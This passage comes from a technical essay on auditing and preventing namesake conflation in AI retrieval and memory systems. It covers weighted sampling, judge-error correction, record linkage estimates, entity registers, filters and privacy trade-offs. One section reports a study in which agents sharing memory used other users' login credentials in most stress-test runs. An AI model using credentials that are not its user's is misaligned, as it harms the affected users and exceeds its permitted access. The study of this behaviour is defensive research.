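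precision = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ(Lᵢ + ½Oᵢ)

Lᵢ is the number of links among inventor i's own records, Oᵢ is the number of links from those records to other people's, and wᵢ is a sampling weight, explained below. Oᵢ is halved because each outward link belongs to two people and would otherwise count twice. In the example, O is 10 × 5 = 50, so this inventor adds 45 to the numerator and 70 to the denominator. With 400 sampled inventors, the typical error of the corrected estimate was between 2 and 3.5 percentage points.

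Naive precision for PatentsView is nearly 100% on every benchmark, but the corrected figures from four labelled datasets range from 79% to 91%. Recall needs much less correction because both records in a missed match belong to the sampled person.

Small benchmarks can also reverse a ranking. Binette and Reiter had two versions of a program sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. On the full set, the better version had an F-measure of 0.87 and the worse one 0.73. On random samples of ten people, the better version still averaged 0.87, but the worse one averaged 0.90 and scored higher 66% of the time. Each photograph could be wrongly grouped with 390 photographs of other people in the full set, compared with 90 in a sample.

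The paper reports that the better version made 30 groups and the worse one 60, but these numbers must be swapped. Sorting 400 photographs into 30 groups creates at least 2,470 pairs within groups, of which at most 1,800 can be correct, so the F-measure can't exceed about 0.84. The worse version therefore put 40 people into 30 groups, and the small test didn't reveal that it had merged different people.

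An auditor can test a sample of questions, but the system has to search the full collection it would search in real use. Otherwise, the audit will miss failures like the one on Amin's Moderna question.

### Drawing the sample and weighting it

If the auditor draws logged questions at random, the share of conflated answers estimates the error rate per answer. But people who attract many questions will dominate the sample, and the system often handles them best. Suppose 200 of 400 sampled answers concern people whom users asked about 100 times each, and 2 of those answers are wrong. The other 200 concern people who came up once, and 20 are wrong. The rate per answer is 22/400, or 5.5%.

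To find the average rate per person, the auditor divides each answer by its relative chance of entering the sample:

rate per person = Σ(eᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

Here eᵢ is 1 if answer i is conflated and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is proportional to the number of questions about the person in answer i. In the example, the weights 1/pᵢ are 0.01 and 1, so the estimate is (0.02 + 20)/(2 + 200), or 9.9%. An operator probably cares more about the 5.5%, but the 9.9% better describes the risk to an ordinary person who appears in the collection.

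Binette and colleagues sampled in a similar way. They drew patent records at random, so an inventor with 100 patents was 100 times as likely to be sampled as an inventor with one. They recommend this for pairwise scores, since large groups contain more of the errors. The method gives poor estimates of scores that count every inventor equally, because the sample contains few inventors with only one or two patents.

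Weighting also lets an auditor sample more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose 10% of questions contain an ambiguous name, and the auditor checks answers to 300 of those questions and 300 others. If 36 answers in the ambiguous group and none in the other group conflate entities, the raw error rate is 36/600, or 6%. The correct overall rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 0%, or 1.2%, so leaving out the weights would overstate the error rate by a factor of five.

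### Records to remove and records to add

The labellers in the patent studies started from the software's own groups. For each sampled record, Binette and colleagues asked them to make two lists:

- **Records to remove** are in the software's group but belong to someone else.
- **Records to add** belong to the sampled inventor but are missing from the group. Labellers found them by searching the database for similar names.

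The true group is the software's group without the records the labeller removed and with the records the labeller added. Two checks catch labelling mistakes. Every removed record must have been in the software's group, and none can be the sampled record.

A reviewer of a cited answer can do the same with passages. The reviewer starts with the passages the answer used for Dick Hanley the swimmer, removes any about the coach, and then searches the collection for others about the swimmer. This search takes up most of the reviewer's time and would be easy to skip.

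Starting from the software's groups saves work, but it hides errors. In the 2023 study, two staff members independently labelled the same 100 inventors, and the corrected precision was 88% with one set of labels and 87% with the other. This agreement is less reassuring because both people started with the same groups and kept them unless they noticed an error. Binette and Reiter later wrote that such labels compare the software's output with a version in which someone has fixed only the sufficiently obvious errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of film and product recommendations, reports that its labelling form displayed an automatic judge's verdict, which similarly biased the human labels towards that verdict.

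An auditor can measure this effect by giving some reviewers the passages in random order, without the system's grouping or any verdict. If these reviewers find 12 merges in answers where the other reviewers found 8, the other reviewers missed at least a third of the merges.

### What no errors in 300 answers means

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a sample of 300 with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. When a sample of n answers contains no errors, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 wrongly says someone has a criminal conviction, an auditor would need about 3,000 answers without a single case.

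Standard formulas for the margin of error fail when a sample contains no errors, because they give a margin of zero. In simulations by Binette and colleagues, some samples of 200 contained no missed matches, so the estimated recall was 100% with no uncertainty. When they sampled groups in proportion to size in that test, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time with 400 groups and close to 95% of the time with 800. An audit of 200 answers can find serious problems, but its margins of error are unreliable.

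The 3/n rule also assumes that the answers are independent. Confusion with the same namesake can make every answer about a person wrong, so 300 answers about 30 people may provide little more information than 30 answers.

### Correcting an automatic judge

A language model can judge many more answers than people can, but its mistakes distort the rate. Its **sensitivity** is the share of conflated answers that it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of clean answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

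true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. At that rate, about 82 of 1,000 answers are conflated, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 clean answers, which brings the total to 120, or 12%.

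So only 62% of the flags are correct, and this precision depends on how common the error is. If an improved search cut the true rate to 1%, the same judge would flag 9 of the 10 conflated answers in a sample of 1,000 and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, and its precision would fall to 15%. Raising its sensitivity to 0.99 would lift precision only to 17%, but raising its specificity to 0.995 would lift it to 65%. For this reason, Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014) recommend in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* that linkages be highly specific rather than highly sensitive, particularly when the outcome under study is rare.

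The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also judged, and this adds uncertainty. For a judge run on n answers, with m₁ conflated and m₀ clean ones checked by people, the approximate 95% margin is

±1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + π²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)

where p is the measured rate, π the corrected rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. (Lee, Zeng and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples.) With 1,000 judged answers and 100 human-checked ones of each kind, the margin around 8.2% is 5.2 points. Most of it comes from the specificity, because false alarms among so many clean answers matter most. Their rule for dividing the human work suggests about five clean answers for every conflated one, which narrows the margin to 4.4 points.

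But if people checked 200 random answers without the judge, the margin would be 3.8 points. Even with unlimited judged answers, the judge's margin would only fall to about 3.7 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of model answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough there to improve on using the same labels for human evaluation alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier benchmark. For rare merges, a judge is often more useful for finding cases to examine than for estimating the rate.

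The correction can also break down:

- **Too few labels.** In the audit of recommendations, the specificity for one film collection rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. This happens whenever the measured rate is lower than the judge's estimated rate of false alarms.
- **An insensitive judge.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in a transaction agent. At a sensitivity of 0.2 with no false alarms, a measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. A measured rate of zero would mean almost nothing.
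- **A weak judge.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

The correction stays valid when the error rate changes, as long as the judge flags the same share of conflated answers and the same share of clean answers as before. An auditor can therefore add extra conflated answers to the human-checked set. The assumption is doubtful if those answers contain crude merges, like the two Senator Grundys, while the live product produces subtle ones, so at least some of them should come from the product itself.

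When several answers concern the same person, the auditor can calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing people at random and keeping all the answers about each one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on them were similar. The researchers drew whole papers at random, redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

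### Estimating the rate from match scores

Error rates estimated from a system's link scores have a poor record, so they are a weak substitute for checking links by hand. Belin's *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques* compared the false-match rates that operators of the US Census Bureau's software could request with the rates they got in a 1986 test census of Los Angeles. A request for 1% produced 6.0%, and a request for one in a million produced 0.67%. Belin blamed the assumption that agreements on different fields are independent.

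Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, proposed learning from scores instead. Their model treats the observed scores as a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, one for true matches and one for false ones, after a transformation that makes the curves roughly normal. Earlier checked data supply the transformation and the relative widths of the curves. For any cutoff C,

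false-match rate = λF(C) / [λF(C) + (1 − λ)T(C)]

where λ is the share of false matches among all the candidate links, and F(C) and T(C) are the shares of false and true matches that score above C. If λ is 0.1 and a cutoff lets through 16% of the false matches and 99.6% of the true ones, the rate is about 1.8%. A stricter cutoff that lets through 2.3% and 91% reduces it to 0.3%, at the price of losing 9% of the true matches.

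In Belin and Rubin's simulations, the method slightly overstated the false-match rate on average, which is the safer direction. The Census Bureau later tried it on far larger files. In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) took records with verified Social Security numbers, hid the numbers, let the software match the records by other details and checked the results against the hidden numbers. The model predicted 2.22% false matches for one set of Medicare records, where the true figure was 0.004%, and 1.67% for one set of commercial data, where the true figure was 6.6%. The scores formed spikes instead of bell curves, and Layne and colleagues concluded that the method did not suit their data.

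Their checking method may be more useful to an auditor than the model. Company filings carry an identifier, so an auditor can hide it, let the system decide which passages belong together and count the mistakes. This test may understate the error rate on other documents, since those with identifiers are often tidier.

Where no identifiers exist, the auditor can add invented records. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*, add enough of them to equal 10% of the larger file. Any link between a real record and an invented one must be false. Suppose the file has 10,000 real records and 1,000 invented ones, and the software makes 600 links to real records and 6 to invented ones. Because there are ten times as many real records as invented ones, about 6 × 10 = 60 of the 600 real links are probably false, or 10%. This works with any matching software,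 but only if the invented people resemble the real ones as closely as real namesakes do. An auditor could add invented namesakes to a copy of the index and look for their facts in the answers.

Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, provide software for both the score-based estimate and the estimate from planted records. When they ran seven linkage packages at their default settings on the same simulated files, the average share of false links ranged from 8% to 51%, so knowing that an operator uses established software is little help in estimating the operator's error rate. Winkler, in *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, thinks that estimating both kinds of error without any checked examples is probably impossible in general.

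### Unequal errors between groups

People tend to have more namesakes where many families share a few surnames, as in Korea. This was one reason the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau objected to matching by name alone. At the 2% acceptance rate used above, the error rate would be 18% for a group whose members typically have ten namesakes and 2% for a group whose members typically have one.

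The scores can widen this gap. Resnick (2017) notes that certain first names and surnames go together because names vary by ethnicity. The match on "Mohammed Khan", which was scored too high, is one example. Such errors will mostly mix up people from the same community.

Binette and colleagues found a gap of about 5% in the F-measure between inventors whose names suggested Asian or Pacific Islander ethnicity and all other inventors. They caution that the gap is not very large given the uncertainty. Software also guessed the ethnicities from names, and such guesses are often wrong for individuals. The gap is a good reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence of how much the system's performance differs between ethnic groups.

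They also warn that calculating the score from only the subgroup's records hides such gaps. Suppose the system has grouped six passages about a woman in the subgroup with four about a namesake outside it. If the auditor first deletes everything about people outside the subgroup, the four passages vanish, and all 15 remaining links are correct. The right method is to choose the people first and keep every link that involves them. This gives 15 correct links and 6 × 4 = 24 false ones, so precision is 15/39, or 0.38.

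Comparing groups takes large samples. If a group has only 40 answers and none is conflated, the group's true conflation rate could still be as high as 7%. An auditor needs about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%, so the auditor has to oversample small groups and weight the results when estimating the overall rate.

The auditor should also compare people with similar numbers of namesakes. If the gap disappears, the extra namesakes probably explain it. If it remains, the system may be handling the names themselves badly. For example, some of the missed matches in the patent data came from names written with the family name first on one patent and last on another.

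## Preventing merges and what prevention costs

Once operators know how often a system merges entities, and at which stage, they can start to reduce those merges. Every available measure also causes other errors, mostly missed matches and refusals, so operators should count those before and after each change.

### Identifiers and descriptions in the index

The earliest place to prevent a merge is the index, where the operator can store, beside each passage, an identifier for the entity it concerns and a short description, such as "American swimmer, born 1936". This takes very little work for company filings, which already carry identifiers, but for most other documents somebody has to work out the identifiers first.

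Two measures that take less work add context without identifiers. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a question-answering system that labels each of its roughly 2.1 million passages with the names of people, places and works. It attaches a name wherever the same characters occur in the passage, its heading or its title, so passages about either Hanley would probably get the same label. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) proposes adding a summary of the whole document to each of its chunks, to keep the retriever from picking chunks from the wrong document. A summary of the coach's article would presumably mention football, so it should separate namesakes better than a bare name. It can't separate two defendants in one judgment, because every chunk of the judgment gets the same summary.

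Hu and colleagues assigned identifiers without any existing list of entities when they built GPTKB 2.0, the knowledge base of 38.4 million statements. The statements come from a language model's memory and not from documents, but the matching problem is much the same. Each entity has an identifier, a name, a description and a list of other names. Suppose the model states that *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The software then takes these steps:

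1. It finds the five stored entities whose names are most similar to "Munich".
2. A language model reads the statement and the five descriptions. It matches "Munich" to one of the five, declares it new, or answers that it is unsure.
3. If the entity is new, the model writes a description, in this case of a 2005 film.
4. The model compares this description with those of stored entities that have exactly the same name, and can still choose a match.

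An uncertain answer leaves the name without an identifier. This may miss a match, but a missed match is easier to repair than a merge because it doesn't mix the facts of two entities.

The last step handles very common names. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", and a list of five candidates will often omit the right one. When Hu and colleagues left the step out, 22 of 100 sampled merges involved an entity that still had duplicates elsewhere. With the step, they found duplicates for only 5 of 100 sampled entities. They also attribute 5 false merges in 100 cases to leaving it out. This is harder to explain, since the step only handles names that the earlier comparison left unmatched.

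Processing many names at once can also cause missed matches. If the software processes two mentions of a new entity at the same time, neither is available as a candidate for the other, and the software creates a separate entity for each. Hu and colleagues therefore handle similar names one at a time until a name has gone through matching more than 50 times.

In a sample of 100 same-name pairs that GPTKB 2.0 kept apart, the two entities in every pair were different. Treating each name as one entity would have conflated 131,990 entities that share 41,275 names. A version built that way lists 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the true number is 21. But the full GPTKB 2.0 run took 70 days, 47.7 million model calls and $6,992.

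A smaller operator probably won't get the same accuracy. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) turned the method into a tool for building single-topic knowledge bases and tested it with smaller open models. Matching entities required about eight times as many model calls per statement as using names alone. Only 78% of merges were correct (95% interval 66–89%), and most errors joined related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the particular god Shamash.

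The tool has a cautious setting that offers the model only candidates similar enough to the new mention. On the topic of Babylon, this raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but the number of entities rose from 662 to 1,104. Giordano and colleagues count the extra entities as duplicates, but some may be genuine, because the cautious run also collected 68% more statements. The setting appears to compare names. If so, it could block the correct merge of "Richard D. Hanley" with "Dick Hanley" and still allow a merge of two men both called Dick Hanley. An operator worried about namesakes needs a stricter test of the descriptions.

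*Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to ordinary documents. Its software, CorpusMap, links each mention to a registered entity, adds a new entity, or leaves the mention unresolved. It then writes a page for each entity and tags every fact with its source document. Jeong and colleagues gave agents a combined score for answer quality and the share of the needed evidence they found. With four GPT models, CorpusMap raised this score by 6.4 to 11.7 points over searching the raw documents, and the agents read 34% to 57% fewer tokens. The study reports no rate of false matches for these results, so the gain doesn't show that CorpusMap prevents merges.

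The cost depends mainly on the model. For a collection of 2,819 documents, building the map cost at most $75 with the cheapest GPT model and up to $4,732 with the most expensive. GPT-5.5's combined score on that collection was 65.6 with no map, 73.6 with the cheap map and 76.6 with one it built itself, so the cheap map provides most of the benefit.

CorpusMap makes pages only for entities that appear in at least two documents. If the swimmer appears in one document and the coach in ten, only the coach gets a page. The swimmer's document is still searchable, but an agent that relies on the pages may find the coach first when looking for the swimmer.

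### Filters on what the model receives

Once passages have identifiers, the retriever can restrict its search to the right entity, which worked well in Amin's tests on company filings. Without identifiers, a filter has to rely on names and context.

Deng and Sinchaisri tested both kinds of clue in their study of memory systems. They first put ten long conversations from a public collection into one memory and asked about speakers who shared a first name. Of the resulting prompts, 54.3% contained a fact from a conversation involving a different speaker with the same name. A filter that kept only facts involving the right participant cut this to 30.1% without losing the facts needed. The remaining errors are probably hard to remove with this filter because the memory stored different speakers under the same name, "john".

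Their second method estimates which person a name refers to. Suppose a user is writing to Sam and mentions "Alex", and the memory contains two people called Alex. With only one recipient, each candidate e gets the score

score(e) = [e is the recipient] + L(e) + 0.25 × 2^(−d/30)

The bracket equals 1 if e is the person the user is writing to and 0 otherwise. L(e) is the strength of the memory's link between e and the recipient, as a share of all the recipient's links, and d is the number of days since the last observation of e. The scores then become probabilities:

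P(e) = exp(score(e)/0.5) / Σ exp(score/0.5)

where the sum covers all the candidates. If the first Alex has 60% of Sam's links and came up today, the score is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. If the second has 10% and last came up 30 days ago, the score is 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225. The first Alex therefore gets a probability of about 78%.

The method keeps facts about the more probable Alex and drops facts about the other. It would do this even at 51%, so an operator may want to add a threshold below which the system asks for clarification. Because the weights are fixed settings, 78% is not a measured chance of being right.

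The table compares this method with two alternatives on an artificial benchmark. The harder test uses people who share a name and have nearly identical facts. A prompt is clean if it contains the correct current fact and no fact that is outdated or about the wrong person.

| Method | Prompts with a wrong person's fact | Clean prompts | Right fact found when the question is about somebody other than the recipient | Clean prompts, harder test |
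|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.1% | 87.7% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Drop facts with relatively low search scores | 0.8% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 90.8% |
| Keep only facts about the recipient | 0% | 99.8% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Estimate who the name refers to | 3.2% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 100% |

The strict filter almost always removes the answer when the user asks about a third person, though it looks best on other questions. The simple score cutoff does surprisingly well, but it is less reliable when namesakes have similar facts. Estimating which person the user means is the best compromise for a general assistant, but it only works if the memory stores namesakes as separate people, not both as "john".

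Retrieving fewer passages is a cruder filter. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) included some questions about a person on whom the memory held no information. Retrieving more memories brought in more profiles of other people, and the model sometimes answered that it didn't remember the person, then described somebody else's habits. The names were different, so a check on names would have caught these errors. But retrieving fewer memories made other answers worse, because when a question needed several facts, one was often missing.

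### Recording whose information it is

In some systems, a merge can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong sentence. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that work for many users of simulated apps and share one memory. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the search returned another user's login details. When the memory contained ordinary notes, the agents rarely used these details, with at most 3 misuses in 60 runs. In a stress test, the memory lacked the current user's details and contained one other person's, presented as the user's own. Seven models used them in 80% to 94% of runs.

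Recording the owner's name in each note, with everything else unchanged, reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. When the name was in a tag at the end of the line, two models still misused the details in 23 and 28 of 35 runs, compared with 4 and 3 when the name came first. The two labels also differed in wording, so position may not explain the whole gap. For these two models, a general instruction to use only the current user's details was less effective than putting the name first, reducing misuse from 31 runs to 13 and 25.

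The results concern login details rather than biographies, but they suggest putting "Dick Hanley, football coach" before a passage instead of adding a warning about namesakes to the prompt.

When So and colleagues filtered by owner, keeping only notes that software attributed to the current user, one model's misuse fell from 35 to 0 of 60 runs, but 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks had no notes left. Adding owner labels later was also unreliable. A language model given a list of users identified the owner of 69% of unlabelled notes, but failed on every note in which the username was a phone number.

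When the label named the wrong owner, misuse returned in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and format. A system should therefore take the owner from the authenticated session when it writes the note. Only a separate store for each user kept other people's details out of the prompt entirely. That is the right design for private data, but a public search engine can't use it, because its users ask about other people.

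### Claims that identify their subject

An operator can tell the generator to identify the subject in every claim, for example by writing "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" instead of "he died in 1970". The generator may still merge the two people by attaching the wrong description, but the error becomes checkable, because the article about the coach does not support the longer sentence. The prose also becomes clumsier.

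Software can also rewrite claims after the answer is finished. Gunjal and Durrett proposed methods for atomic claims in 2024, and *DecMetrics* (2025) describes one of them as adding context for clarity and precision. The software should take that context from the question and the answer, never from the cited passage. If it reads the passage about the coach, it may produce "Dick Hanley, the football coach, died in 1970". The passage supports this sentence, so the merge is hidden. If it reads the biography, it should produce "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", which a competent check will reject.

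If the context leaves several reasonable meanings open, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs its model to stop and output "Cannot be decontextualized". The check in *TriQua* (2026) instead passes a claim if the original text is equally vague, and fails it if it leaves out a detail the original text provides. This is a fair way to judge the software that split the answer, since the software didn't cause the vagueness. But an audit for conflation should count a claim as "cannot tell" if it doesn't specify which Hanley it means.

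*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that judging whether a claim stands alone is subjective, and proposes measuring how the claim affects the fact-checking verdict. An auditor could test "Dick Hanley died in 1970" with and without "born in 1936". If adding the birth year changes the verdict from supported to unsupported, the shorter claim left out something important.

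When the question contains only a shared name, the system can write a separate answer for each person with that name, and worked examples in the prompt help some models do this. Separate answers work for two Hanleys but not for 40 people with the same name. They also include information about people the user didn't ask about.

### Asking which one, or declining

Asking the user to clarify is often better, but models seldom do it unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, some because of shared names. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of cases. Retrieved passages made all of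 them less likely to ask.

The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, but *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a later test. Its five models recognised conflicts between memories about a user more reliably than they asked a targeted question. Operators should therefore let separate software trigger the question, for instance when more than one identifier in the retrieved passages fits the name.

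In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the intended meaning of an ambiguous question by asking the user. Most of the questions came from AmbigDocs. The models saw no documents, so they could learn which meaning was intended only by asking a simulated user. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right meaning in 83.9% of conversations, with an average of 1.4 turns, while K2-V2, which almost never asked, did so in 39.1%. Asking more didn't always help, since K2-Think V2 took 4.1 turns and reached only 74.5%.

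With vague users, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed 2.0 turns instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71.1% to 67.1%. Llama 4 Maverick also needed more turns, but its success rate stayed at about 77%.

These results probably transfer poorly to people with a famous namesake. Ta and colleagues removed obscure biographies and questions where one meaning clearly dominates, then treated the remaining meanings as equally likely. Real users who type a famous singer's name usually mean the singer, and most would find a clarifying question annoying.

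The costs used to set the earlier thresholds for human review can also be used to help decide when to ask the user which person they mean. If a question costs the user as much as a review, the system should ask whenever its chance of having the right person is below 97.5%, or below 99.75% for a claim about a crime. This assumes the user can answer. An employer who has only an applicant's name may not know which of several descriptions fits, and a guess from them would be worse than no answer.

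The remaining option is to decline to answer. Deng and Sinchaisri gave their systems 60 requests that the memory couldn't answer. Without a rule for declining, every method returned another person's fact of the requested type. One rule allowed an answer only if the memory held the requested type of fact about a sufficiently probable person. It blocked all 60 requests and only 0.2% of answerable ones, but it needed a fixed list of six types of fact. A general rule based on search scores blocked none of the 60, yet it blocked 15.8% of answerable requests. On the public conversations, it blocked 95.0% of unanswerable requests but also 73.9% of answerable ones.

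A system will refuse more questions about people with common names. In the earlier example, a passage that matched a woman's name and occupation had odds of only 2.1 of being about her, because 40 people shared her name. If she had just one namesake, the same evidence would give odds above 39, enough to accept the match. A system that uses the same threshold for everyone can therefore answer a question about one surgeon but refuse the same question about another with an equally good record. Refusals will also be more common for groups with fewer surnames.

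### Checks and labels on the finished answer

Once the operator has tested it on namesakes, an entity-attribution check can catch merges that get past the earlier measures. Rewriting flagged sentences or having a person review them is safer than removing them automatically, when time allows.

Readers can help catch merges if each citation shows whom its source is about. "Source: Wikipedia, Dick Hanley, American football coach" beside a sentence about a swimmer would reveal the merge without the reader having to open the source. This description should come from the source's title or stored description, because the generator may describe both sources as being about the swimmer.

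Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) provide the closest evidence for this in *GPTKB 2.0*, a paper on the web interface to their knowledge base. They had software check 1,000 statements against web pages, with and without a description of each statement's subject. The software judged 92.8% true and 0.5% false with the description, and 80.0% true and 7.7% false without it. The statements were the same both times, so without descriptions the software probably mistook some subjects for other entities. Human readers may behave differently, but they would have the same trouble with a name that has no description.

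The interface also displays the candidates the model compared for each entity and the context it had. If someone complains about a merge, staff can use a record like this to find the decision that caused it, which they couldn't do from a corrected sentence alone. But if the index has already merged two people, its description will also be wrong and will make the answer look more reliable than it is.

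### The privacy cost of telling people apart

The details that separate namesakes are personal data. To avoid confusing one woman with the 39 others who share her name, a system may need the others' birth years, jobs and towns, including those of people nobody has searched for. Jeong and colleagues warn that their entity pages may gather private information scattered across a collection, or reveal documents to users who lack permission to see them. They recommend building and serving the map according to the documents' permissions, for example with a separate version for each access level.

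An identity filter does not provide that protection. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that their methods rank facts but do not control access, and that removing a fact from search does not delete it. If somebody asks for deletion, the operator also has to remove the stored details and the links derived from them.

An operator can limit the privacy risk by collecting only the details needed to tell people apart. For the woman with 39 namesakes, occupation and birth year raised the probability of a match to 99.2%. A home address would add little to that and could do much more damage in a leak. A full date of birth is unnecessary if the year separates the candidates, and a name that only one person in the collection has may need no extra details. Readers need even less detail than the system does, since "football coach" is enough to tell one Hanley from the other.

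People with common names are still worse off, because the system either refuses more questions about them or holds more data about them. Asking the user which person they mean reduces both problems, because the user often knows the distinguishing detail.

### Where to start

A small team that searches its own documents can begin with the cheap measures:

1. Put the document's title, its identifier if it has one, and a short description at the start of every chunk.
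2. If the question is about a known entity, search only that entity's documents. Search passages without identifiers separately and mark them as unconfirmed.
3. If the retrieved passages cover several entities that fit the question, ask the user which one is meant or answer separately for each.
4. Show the stored description beside each citation.
5. Add an entity-attribution check for claims that could do serious harm.

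The first four steps need few extra model calls. A team that doesn't already need a knowledge graph has no reason to build one to prevent merges, since poor matching would create merges in the index that weren't in the original documents.

A large search provider should start with the most harmful claims. It can't identify everybody on the web, and many of the people it describes will never see the answer, so it can't wait for complaints. A reasonable order is:

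1. Check every claim about a crime, fraud or sanction against the identity of the person or company, and leave it out if the result is "cannot tell". This will omit some true convictions, but for accusations a false match is usually much worse.
2. Record each confirmed merge as a pair of entities that must stay separate, and apply that record to later answers. The statement about Butner that Keene says appeared again a year after his complaint is the kind of error this should prevent.
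3. Build a register of entities, beginning with the most widely shared names, and allow the matching software to leave mentions unresolved.
4. For an ambiguous name, show a short list of people to choose from before writing a summary.
5. Publish refusal rates by number of namesakes, which would show how much more often the system declines to answer about people with common names.
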